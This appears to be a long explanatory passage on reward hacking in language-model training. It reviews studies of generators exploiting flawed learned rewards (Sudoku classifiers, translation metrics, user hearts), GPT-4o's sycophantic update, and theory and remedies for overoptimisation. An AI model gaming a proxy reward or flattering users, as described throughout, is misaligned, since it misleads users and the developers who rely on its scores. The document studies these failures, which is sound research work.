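The 500 mislabelled grids made up only 0.05% of a million examples, but they were the only ones ending in 7, so every example with that ending was labelled "valid". When Pang and colleagues gave the classifier 1,000 other invalid grids ending in 7, it accepted all of them. The held-out test could not expose this error because any grids ending in 7 in the test data were also mislabelled, so accepting them counted as correct.

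During training, the share of the generator's grids ending in 7 settled at around 85%. A generator trained only to imitate the grids labelled "valid", including the mislabelled ones, completed 74.7% of its grids correctly. Imitation reproduces a rare error about as often as it occurs in the data, while reward training makes the error more common for as long as it increases the reward.

The experiment is contrived. All the errors shared one feature that occurred nowhere else, and Pang and colleagues set the KL penalty at whatever strength gave the highest reward. They claim only that such failures can happen, and leave open how easily they happen in practice. Random mistakes would give a generator much less to exploit, but human mistakes often have a pattern. Pang and colleagues give the example of a project to train a negotiating system, where careless annotators label every long paragraph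 as effective and long nonsense later scores well as a result.

### When a harmless detail predicts quality

In the second Sudoku dataset, every label was correct. The invalid grids were random, and nine random digits almost always include a repeat, so checking the last nine numbers for repeats was enough to classify nearly all the examples. The generator learned to avoid repeats in those nine numbers and mostly ignored the other rules. Of its grids with no repeat there, 92.8% were invalid, and those invalid grids still received an average reward of 0.98.

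Pang and colleagues found the same problem in translation from Chinese to English. Expert annotators had marked up to five of the most serious errors in each translation. A network learned from these marks to predict whether each token was free of error, and its prediction became the token's reward. An ellipsis ("...") has little meaning to get wrong, and 98.3% of those in the annotated translations were error-free. As training went on, the share of the model's translations containing an ellipsis rose to more than three quarters.

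The translations did not improve. BLEU, the word-overlap score, was 23.1 for the ordinary model and never exceeded 21.0 in the reward-trained runs. In other runs, the model came to favor other tokens. One was "conduct", which made up only 0.01% of the annotated tokens and was error-free in about 95% of its uses. That run produced a sentence in which countries "have been able to conduct the evidence in the dissemination of the virus". In another run, the phrase "in accordance with" began to appear more often. Pang and colleagues suspect that banning particular words would only lead the model to favor less obvious ones.

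ChatGPT has since developed a similar habit, increasingly putting goblins and gremlins into its metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), uses of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, that reward gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem.

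The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". But the words also became more common in training samples without that personality, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI believes that later training on the model's own outputs helped spread them. The case shows how a stray preference for a word can spread, but it doesn't show that human labels were the source, because OpenAI does not explain how it built the reward.

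### When the optimiser leaves familiar ground

The third kind of flaw is a gap in the data. In the last Sudoku experiment, every labelled grid ended in 1, so nothing in training determined what the classifier would output for other endings. It wrongly accepted 1 in 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 in 1,000 with other endings. A held-out test drawn from the same data would miss these errors because it contains only grids that end in 1.

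Pang and colleagues also trained a system to summarise clusters of news articles, aiming for each summary to be faithful to every article in its cluster. The reward came from a classifier fitted to human judgements of faithfulness, which was right 79% of the time on test data. The shortest summary people had judged was seven tokens long, but after training, more than 90% of the system's summaries had at most two. A two-token summary can hardly contradict an article, so classifying these as faithful was arguably correct. But the designers also wanted the summaries to contain some information, and no example in the data trained the classifier to give low scores to summaries that didn't.

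The next failure is subtler. BLEURT, the learned translation score from the previous section, was the reward for a German–English system, and training raised the system's average BLEURT on the test set from 63.9 to 65.5. But when Pang and colleagues looked only at source sentences of more than 180 tokens, they found that the translations became more repetitive as their BLEURT scores rose.

Repetition here means the share of three-word sequences in a translation that are repeats. Of the 247,157 human-rated translations used to train BLEURT, only 58 had a share above 40%. BLEURT's training data therefore contained almost no bad repetition, and BLEURT didn't penalise it. When BLEURT was used as the reward, translations above 40% had an average BLEURT score of 42.7 during training, and those below 20% averaged 42.3. BLEURT can still be useful as a reward, since training on it reduced omissions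 in the 2021 experiments. But an average over a whole test set can easily hide a failure on its longest sentences.

Pang and colleagues consider two main remedies. One is to keep the generator close to the model it started from, usually with a KL penalty. In the BLEURT experiment, repetition remained a problem even with a large penalty, and the starting model may have its own faults, like the translation models whose most probable output was empty. The other is to keep collecting human judgements on the generator's latest outputs and refit the reward. This should deal with two-token summaries quickly, since any rater would notice them. But it is expensive when the raters have to be professional translators, and it doesn't correct mistakes that new raters share with the old ones.

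### Choosing translations by vote

These errors also do damage when no training takes place and the learned score only selects among finished texts. The clearest evidence comes from a translation method called minimum Bayes risk decoding, which works like a vote. A program first draws a set C of translations of the source sentence x, typically around 100, by sampling from the model. It compares each translation h with every other translation h′, using a metric u that treats h′ as if it were the correct reference. It then returns the translation with the highest average score:

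$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{h\in C}\ \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{h'\in C}u(x,h,h')$$

A good translation should resemble most of the other samples, while an odd mistake should appear in only a few. If 90 of 100 samples give a year as 1970, a translation that gives 1980 differs from nearly all of them, so it should not be selected.

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found that a learned metric sometimes favours a mistranslation. They used COMET, a network trained on human judgements of translation quality, which agrees with human raters better than word-overlap scores do. From one set of German–English samples, COMET selected "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980", but the year in the source is 1970. chrF++, an older metric that counts shared characters and words, selected a translation with the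 right year.

A manual check of about 2,000 sentences found the same pattern. With BLEU as the metric, 4.4% of the numbers were wrong, and with chrF++ 4.6% were. The rate was 7.2% with one version of COMET and 16.6% with a later version, which its developers had fitted to scores based on experts' error marks. More detailed human judgements did not prevent the problem, which was worse in this case.

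To find the cause, Amrhein and Sennrich slightly altered correct translations and measured how far the average COMET score fell. Changing a random noun, by one letter or entirely, lowered it by 0.232, compared with 0.068 for a person's name and only 0.037 for a number. A wrong number therefore lowers the score, but slightly smoother wording can offset the drop. The gap remained when they scored translations against good human references instead of the model's own samples.

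They then tried to repair COMET by retraining it with about 61,000 extra translations, each containing a damaged number or name and given a lower score. This reduced the errors, but the better of the two word-overlap metrics still outperformed COMET on both numbers and names. They suspect that the language model inside COMET represents different numbers in very similar ways, which would be hard to undo with a few more examples.

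### Grading with a different metric

A metric that selects the translations can't also grade them, because it will score its own selections highly even if they are bad. Researchers have often assumed that grading with a second metric avoids this. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested the assumption with human raters. They sampled 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model now several generations old, and used each metric to select one. For metrics that need no reference, they took the translation with the highest score, which is best-of-n with n = 128. For the others, they used the voting method. Raters then marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs.

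Selecting translations with a learned metric improved their scores on that metric and often on other learned metrics. Human raters generally found the selected translations no better than those from greedy decoding. In four combinations of metric and language pair, the raters found the selected translations significantly worse, even though other learned metrics scored them significantly higher.

In one Chinese sentence, a seller says that an item has not shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL, two of the strongest metrics, both selected a fluent English translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. The rater gave that translation 11 penalty points, compared with 1 for the greedy translation. Grading MetricX's selection with XCOMET-XXL would not have caught the mistake, because XCOMET-XXL selected the same translation.

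Kovacs and colleagues call this reward hacking, and it fits the definition, since the proxy rose while human ratings stayed flat or fell. The result conflicts with earlier studies, in which people preferred translations selected by a single learned metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mainly from fluency. Modern language models already write fluently, so selection adds less and the metric's errors matter more. This explanation is plausible, but each translation had only one rater, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

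The best method combined several metrics, both learned and word-overlap ones. It ranked all 128 translations under each metric and took the one with the best average rank. Raters preferred its translations to those from greedy decoding by a clear margin overall, and to those from every other method in five of the six language pairs. This is probably because the metrics have different errors, so a translation that exploits one metric ranks lower under the others. For the seller's message, two other metrics gave the out-of-stock version lower scores, and the combination avoided it. An average of only MetricX and XCOMET-XXL would have selected it. Combining metrics helps only as far as their errors differ, which is hard to guarantee when so many are trained on the same human ratings.

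### Two names for one kind of network

Most of this evidence concerns evaluation metrics, which researchers built to compare translation systems. It applies to reward models too. As Gehrmann (2025) points out in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, both take a generated text, output a score and are meant to match human judgement, and both tend to overrate long or confident answers. Yet in his analysis of citations from 2021 to 2025, fewer than 10% of the papers cited by researchers in either field came from the other.

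To show the effect of this, Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a three-year-old translation metric, on a test for reward models in which the task is to identify the better of two similar translations. CometKiwi has 550 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. For translations into Chinese it was right 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o, the better of the two large language models in the comparison. For translations into German it nearly matched the better model, at 68% against 69%. It did much worse on translations into English, at 59% for both source languages, where GPT-4o had 71% and 77%. An old metric is clearly not a general replacement for a reward model, but the test had not included one even as a baseline.

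A metric usually covers one quality in one task, while a reward model for a chatbot has to score everything from poems to refusals, by standards that vary between companies. Gehrmann recommends that researchers working on metrics and reward models share methods but keep their models separate, because a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The results of Kovacs and colleagues suggest that separating the models isn't enough if they have similar faults.

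### Rewards from users' reactions

Chatbot companies can also collect judgements from their users, in far greater numbers than paid raters could supply. Users usually rate a single answer on its own.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with the heart that users of its chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. Han and colleagues trained a network on a million replies to predict whether a user would leave a heart, then checked it against live tests of ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly to earn hearts. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in the rate of hearts was 0.95, which is much stronger validation than most rewards get.

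They next used the prediction as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the version with a larger weight received 28% more. But helpfulness and safety scores fell, and over-optimising for hearts led to replies that kept ending with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation warmly, so a warm farewell probably predicts a heart without making the reply any more useful. The network's predictions of hearts were largely accurate, so testing it against more hearts could not have revealed the problem, which was treating a heart as a sign of a good answer.

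The best-known failure of this kind was an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

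The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considers such clicks useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but concedes that they can favour agreeable answers. It believes the update as a whole weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update also included changes to memory and to the freshness of the data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and reports no test that isolates the effect of the clicks, so their contribution is likely but unproven.

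The checks before release failed too. OpenAI had no specific evaluation for sycophancy, and the model did well on its general ones. The company also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials use both thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side comparisons of answers, so asking people to choose between two replies does not guarantee that anyone will notice flattery. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users' response was positive, and later called that the wrong decision.

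## Why is a reward that usually agrees with people still unsafe to maximise?

An optimiser searches for the few texts with the highest scores. A reward can be badly wrong on those texts even if it is right on nearly all others, as happened with the Sudoku classifiers.

### Rankings that agree can still be hacked

In 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of when a proxy reward could be hacked at all. They compare policies by expected reward, written J, which for text is the average reward of what the policy writes. A true reward and a proxy form a hackable pair if they rank some two policies, π and π′, in opposite orders:

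$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi)<J_{\text{true}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)>J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')$$

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and no change that raises the proxy can lower the true reward. A reward that gives everything the same number is unhackable alongside any other, because it never ranks one policy above another. Skalse and colleagues call such rewards trivial and set them aside.

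"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls a pair of rewards unhackable if no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. It proves that, over the set of all randomised policies, two rewards that each score some policies higher than others are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order. The theorem covers any decision process with finitely many states and actions, which includes writing texts of limited length.

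Requiring two rewards to rank every policy in the same order is much stricter than requiring them to rank every text in the same order. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy rewards of 0, 1.5 and 2, so both rewards rank the answers in the same order. A steady policy always writes the second answer. A mixed policy writes the third answer 60% of the time and the first 40% of the time. The mixed policy has a higher expected true reward than the steady one (1.2 against 1) but a lower expected proxy reward (1.2 against 1.5). Switching from the mixed policy to the steady one therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so this pair of rewards is hackable.

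A mixture of the best and worst answers is worth as much as the second answer when it contains the best one 50% of the time under the true reward, or 75% of the time under the proxy. Any share between those two, not just 60%, makes the mixture better than the second answer on the true reward and worse on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues use this kind of argument for part of their proof.

The conflict disappears only if the two shares are equal for every answer. For a single prompt, the proxy must then equal the true reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. With many prompts, the multiplier must be the same for all of them, though the constant can vary. A reward fitted to human judgements will not meet this condition exactly.

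The standard is easier to meet when policies cannot act randomly. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans some of three rooms, all equally important to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because a plan with a higher proxy reward never has a lower true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. Some useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour. This result applies to a developer choosing among ten saved versions of a model, although the theorem doesn't supply the proxy. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy does not help, because that set still contains infinitely many mixtures of policies.

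Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward may never be hacked, and they call their own definition arguably too strict. In the three-answer example, the two standard optimisers do no harm. Best-of-n depends only on the ranking, so it returns the same answer that careful readers would pick from the same draws. Lowering β, the strength of the KL penalty, moves the optimal policy's probability from lower-ranked answers to higher-ranked ones, so the expected true reward can only rise. Training could still do harm, because a network might learn to write the decent second answer reliably before the third, and so give up a mixture that readers preferred.

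### The winner's curse

In practice the proxy ranks some texts differently from people, and selection then favours the texts it overrates. Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-n to an auction in which each bidder estimates what an item is worth. The highest bid usually comes from someone who overestimated, so the winner pays too much, which economists call the winner's curse.

A simple model shows how much selection loses this way. Let each text's proxy score be its true quality plus an error, where quality and error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution (an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of a text with proxy score s:

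$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality}\mid s]=s\cdot\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality}+\text{variance of error}}$$

With equal variances, half of any high score is quality and half is luck. The table applies this to best-of-n.

| n | KL divergence | Proxy score of chosen text | True quality of chosen text | True quality with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
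| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

With n draws, the output's divergence from the reference model is exactly log n − (n−1)/n in this simple model. It grows slowly, reaching only 8.21 at 10,000 draws.

The gap between the proxy score and the true quality keeps widening, from 1.09 at n = 10 to 2.72 at n = 10,000. Extra draws also improve the true quality by less. Going from 10 to 100 adds 0.68, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 0.43. But the true quality never falls, so someone who trusted the proxy score would get worse text than they expected, but better text than if they had drawn fewer samples.

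### When quality falls

A second scorer, used in place of the noisy one, measures quality perfectly except that a glitch adds 10 points to one text in every thousand, good or bad. The true quality of the chosen text is 1.52 at n = 10 and 2.27 at n = 100. It then drops to 1.37 at n = 1,000 and about 0.89 at n = 3,000, because the larger draws usually include a text with the glitch, which gets the highest score whatever its quality.

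The glitchy scorer would agree with people on 99.9% of random pairs of texts, and the noisy scorer on only 75%. Yet at n = 1,000, the noisy scorer selects much better texts. Agreement with people on random pairs is therefore a poor guide to which scorer is safer to optimise hard.

The glitch is a crude version of a heavy tail, in which the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. A normally distributed error exceeds 10 standard deviations about once in 10²³ cases. If the chance of exceeding x is instead 1/x², an error exceeds 10 once in a hundred cases and 1,000 once in a million.

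*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses the effect of such errors, assuming that error and quality are independent and that the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the quality's. If a program keeps only texts whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold eventually brings their average quality back to that of the reference model, because almost every text above a very high threshold scored that high through a huge error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle behind Gehrmann's advice to keep metrics and reward models separate.

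A KL penalty does not prevent this, because a rare change adds very little to the KL divergence. Suppose the reference model's proxy rewards exceed x with probability 1/x². A new policy behaves like the reference model 99.5% of the time and otherwise writes a text with a reward above 1,000. Its average reward rises by about 5 or more, for a KL divergence of only about 0.04. If the threshold is a million and the policy writes such texts only 0.0005% of the time, the same gain requires a KL divergence of less than 0.0001. The true quality hardly changes in either case, since nearly all the texts are the same as before. If the chance of exceeding x were instead e⁻ˣ, a light tail, the first policy would have a KL divergence of about 5.

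Kwa and colleagues prove that this works for any heavy-tailed reward. They also prove that if quality and error are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's true quality without limit.

They tested two open reward models to see which case applies. A model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and its scores looked roughly normally distributed. The other model, Starling 7B, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a chat model, but its scores for random tokens were harder to classify. A search found token sequences that Starling overrated, but they were extremely improbable. A policy that used the best of them 1% of the time would reach a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

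That is moderately good news about heavy tails, but it comes from only two models. The tests measured the tail of the whole reward, and Kwa and colleagues infer the tail of the error from it. They also concede that error and quality are probably not independent in practice, which weakens the reassuring theorem.

Quality can also fall without a heavy tail if the proxy's errors are worst among its highest-scoring texts. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model fitted to data in which longer answers are always better. The model may keep rewarding length far beyond the range in that data, where extra words no longer help.

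Khalaf and colleagues built a case like this. They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy equal to the true reward, except among the highest-scoring answers, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. If the reversal affects only the top 5%, the chance that best-of-n picks an answer from that group grows with n, as it did for the padded summary in the first section, and reaches 92% at n = 50.

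### Measuring the rise and fall

These toy scorers illustrate a possible problem, which Gao and colleagues measured in language models. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, as the judge. Its "gold" score counted as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of texts, always preferring the text with the higher gold score, and fitted smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to these labels. They then optimised language models against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

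The gold score generally rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fit the gain over the starting model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

RL stands for reinforcement learning. The numbers α and β come from fitting the curves to the data separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how soon the proxy's errors outweigh the gains.

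The gain peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd.

With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 or about 1,400 draws. By d = 5, the gain is back to zero. Halving β moves the peak to d = 5, which would take about 200 billion draws. A proxy with a small enough β is therefore safe in practice for best-of-n, because nobody will draw enough texts to pass the peak.

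Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that its predictions held up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is less satisfactory near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons improved the proxies, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not. When the language model being optimised had 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, it started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

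Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimised. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the gold model can also score answers wrongly. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a small proxy returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, which scored −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an explanation of potholes, which scored 0.55, more than the correct answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out differences between the labels and what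 people really want. The proxy and gold models may also share mistakes, in which case the gold score would miss some of the hacking.

### Does quality turn only once?

Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve has a single peak. Khalaf and colleagues offer a theorem that would make this a general rule. Under this theorem, as an optimiser's setting increases, the expected true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. The curve can therefore have four shapes: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise (which they call reward grokking) and steady decline.

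The theorem mainly requires that the true reward is bounded and that raising the setting shifts probability smoothly towards texts with higher proxy rewards, in a technical sense that best-of-n satisfies. It does not restrict how the true reward varies with the proxy.

The theorem fails as stated, and the glitchy scorer is a counterexample. The quality of the texts it chooses rises, falls, and then rises again, from about 0.89 at n = 3,000 to 1.50 at n = 10,000. With 10,000 draws, about ten texts have the glitch, and best-of-n picks the best of those. Capping quality at some very high value would satisfy the theorem's boundedness condition without changing these figures. The proof applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with the setting.

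With one more condition, the expected true reward under best-of-n is sure to change direction at most once as n increases. The condition is that the average true reward also changes direction at most once when plotted against the texts' rank by proxy reward. Many real proxies may well meet this condition, but a developer who raises n until quality drops should not assume that quality will never rise again at larger n.

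### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of human data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to fit the proxy and K is the largest KL divergence allowed, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

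The argument treats alignment as picking the best answer from many. If the true rewards of possible answers are normally distributed, the best of m answers is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above average. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the data can't identify anything better than the best of 2M. A policy limited to a divergence of K can pick roughly the best of eᴷ answers. The lower of these two limits determines the gain. The full version also accounts for the fraction of answers relevant to any given prompt, which reduces the useful data.

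More data therefore helps very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only 40%. The law also suggests that the divergence budget should grow with log M, so ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that any amount of optimisation reached. With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than its square root did. The evidence for some kind of logarithm is therefore strong, but the case for the square root rests more on the theory and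 on the larger proxies.

Gao and colleagues saw the gold score decline, but the law does not predict this, because its formula stays flat once K exceeds log M. The experiments also involved only selecting or reweighting finished texts, without training the language model or using human judges.

### Restraining the optimiser

Since a learned reward is almost certainly hackable, Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting the optimisation or the set of policies, and validating the resulting policy before deployment. The usual way to limit optimisation is a KL penalty, but the evidence for it is mixed. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, a penalty raised the proxy score at any given KL divergence but left the gold score at that divergence unchanged, so it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. They warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training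 settings, and they ran their other experiments without a penalty.

Stopping early can still keep a policy from passing the peak. But the penalty doesn't show where the peak is, so choosing its strength well requires some measurement of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues add that the penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has, since the outcome also depends on the kind of error in the reward.

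Bounding the reward is an easy way to protect against heavy-tailed errors. If no text can score above 1, a policy can't get a huge average reward by occasionally writing one vastly overrated text. The bound has to apply to each text. Kwa and colleagues show that bounding the average reward instead makes matters worse when errors have heavy tails, because the policy can get nearly the maximum from a few extreme texts and improving the rest would add little.

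Bounding the reward does not remove moderate errors at the top of the scale. In the summary example from the first section, no reward exceeded 2, yet strong optimisation still produced almost only padded text. Squashing rewards into a fixed range also doesn't change which text best-of-n selects, as long as the rewards keep their order.

Pessimism lowers the scores of individual texts that the reward model is likely to misjudge. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this with a second network. They train it to reproduce the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. When an answer is unusual, the second network predicts badly, and a multiple of its prediction error comes off the answer's score:

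$$\text{cautious score}=\text{reward}-\lambda\times\text{prediction error}$$

They tested this with a small Llama model on three sets of reasoning problems whose answers a program can check. They trained the second network only on the first set, GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K: best n | GSM8K: n = 512 | MATH-500: best n | MATH-500: n = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard: best n | BIG-Bench Hard: n = 512 |
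|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward and pessimism | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Pessimism alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

Pessimism removed most of the decline on GSM8K and also raised the peak. On the other two sets, selecting by pessimism alone worked best, so including the reward model's score made the choices worse. Part of the benefit may come from choosing typical answers, which are often correct for reasoning problems. That would help less with a task such as writing a story, where a typical answer can be dull.

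Yu and colleagues argue that restraints on the whole distribution of texts are too conservative, because they penalise every unfamiliar answer equally, including good ones. Their own penalty is more selective because it focuses on what is unfamiliar to the reward model, but it can still reject an excellent answer that is unusual. It is also unlikely to help when the reward misjudges text that looks ordinary, such as a fluent translation with the wrong year. On GSM8K at n = 512, a low weight λ gave 72.5% correct and a high one 81.0%, so a developer needs some known correct answers to tune λ.

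Khalaf and colleagues propose a method called hedging, which tunes the strength of selection directly and explicitly requires true rewards to do so. One version replaces best-of-n with a softer rule that picks one of the n texts, each with a probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy reward). Here λ sets how strongly selection follows the proxy. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and at very high λ the rule becomes ordinary best-of-n. Their algorithm uses a sample of texts with both proxy and true rewards to find the λ at which the true reward stops improving.

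When the proxy was constructed to be wrong about only the top 5% of answers, the tuned rule achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from roughly n = 50 onwards. Khalaf and colleagues also tested small proxies fitted to a gold model's preferences, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. The tuned rule reached the peak in true reward and avoided the decline in cases where hacking occurred. If a proxy was harmful from the start, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

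The tuning happens only once for each proxy, but it depends on good judgements of the right texts. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these judgements from a stronger reward model or from a language model acting as a judge, though both make errors. Most of the careful judging should go to the texts that the proxy scores highest. At n = 1,000, the chosen text almost always comes from the top 1% of proxy scores, and a random sample of 100 texts contains only about one from that group.

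## Why ask people to compare two texts instead of scoring one?

Developers who fit a reward to human judgements can collect absolute scores or preference comparisons, and most choose comparisons. As Song, Xie and colleagues note in *IRPM* (2026), they still commonly train reward models this way. The usual argument for doing so makes five claims:

- People can recognise better writing without being able to write a formula for it.
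- A comparison cancels the rater's personal scale.
- Comparing is easier than scoring, and people do it more consistently.
- Enough comparisons make it possible to recover a usable reward.
- People can compare the model's latest outputs, so the judgements keep up with training.

Only the claims about the rater's scale and about ease favour comparing over scoring. Recognising good writing and judging the latest outputs are advantages of human judgement over formulas, whether people score texts or compare them. The claim about recovering a reward addresses the objection that a choice between two texts contains much less information than two scores.

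### What any human judgement offers

In *Lecture 8* of a course on training models with human feedback, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot, and asks which is better. Most readers could answer, but it is hard to imagine a formula that ranks such poems reliably. Lambert argues that people and models can tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. He says developers turn to preferences when a task has no right answer.

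Human judgment works only for qualities that a reader notices. A rater who can't read German won't see that a fluent translation has the wrong year, and a hurried rater may mistake length for thoroughness. When a program can check the relevant fact, it may do better than a person. These limits don't help us choose between comparing and scoring, because someone who can pick the better of two poems can also give them a 4 and a 6.

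Judgements of the latest outputs can correct failures such as the two-token summaries. In Rafailov and colleagues' basic recipe, a developer samples pairs of answers from the reference model and people choose between them. Reusing a public dataset is cheaper, but its texts may come from a different model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first train the reference model on the preferred answers, which reduces the mismatch.

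Developers can refresh scores in the same way. Users of Meta's chatbot, for example, could leave a heart on whatever version was live. Song and colleagues consider scores for single texts more costly to collect at scale than comparisons, but comparisons can miss a flaw that both texts share. If training has led a model to end every reply with an affectionate farewell, both texts in a new pair will have one, so choosing between them can't penalise it. A rater giving scores could mark both down. Pairing some new replies with older ones would avoid the problem.

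### The rater's personal scale

Suppose a strict rater and a lenient rater would score the same two texts like this:

| | Bad text | Good text |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 3 | 5 |
| Lenient rater | 6 | 8 |

Suppose a strict rater would score a good text 5 and a bad one 3, while a lenient rater would score them 8 and 6. Both think the good text is better by two points. But if each text gets only one score, and the strict rater happens to get the good text, it scores 5 and the bad text scores 6, which reverses their order. With the opposite assignment, the order is right but the gap is five points instead of two. When a reward model is fitted to many such scores, the difference between raters adds noise.

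If either rater sees both texts and chooses, the good text wins. In the simplest model of what happened, rater j's score for text y is the quality q(y) plus a personal offset b_j, and the offset disappears when the same rater's two scores are subtracted:

$$\big[q(y_1)+b_j\big]-\big[q(y_2)+b_j\big]=q(y_1)-q(y_2)$$

Real scales can differ in more complicated ways. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) describes a moderate and an extreme reviewer who both score from 0 to 1. A 0.2 from the moderate reviewer means the same as a 0.1 from the extreme one, while a 0.3 means the same as a 0.9. Subtraction no longer removes the difference, but both reviewers still rank the texts in the same order, as long as each gives better texts higher scores.

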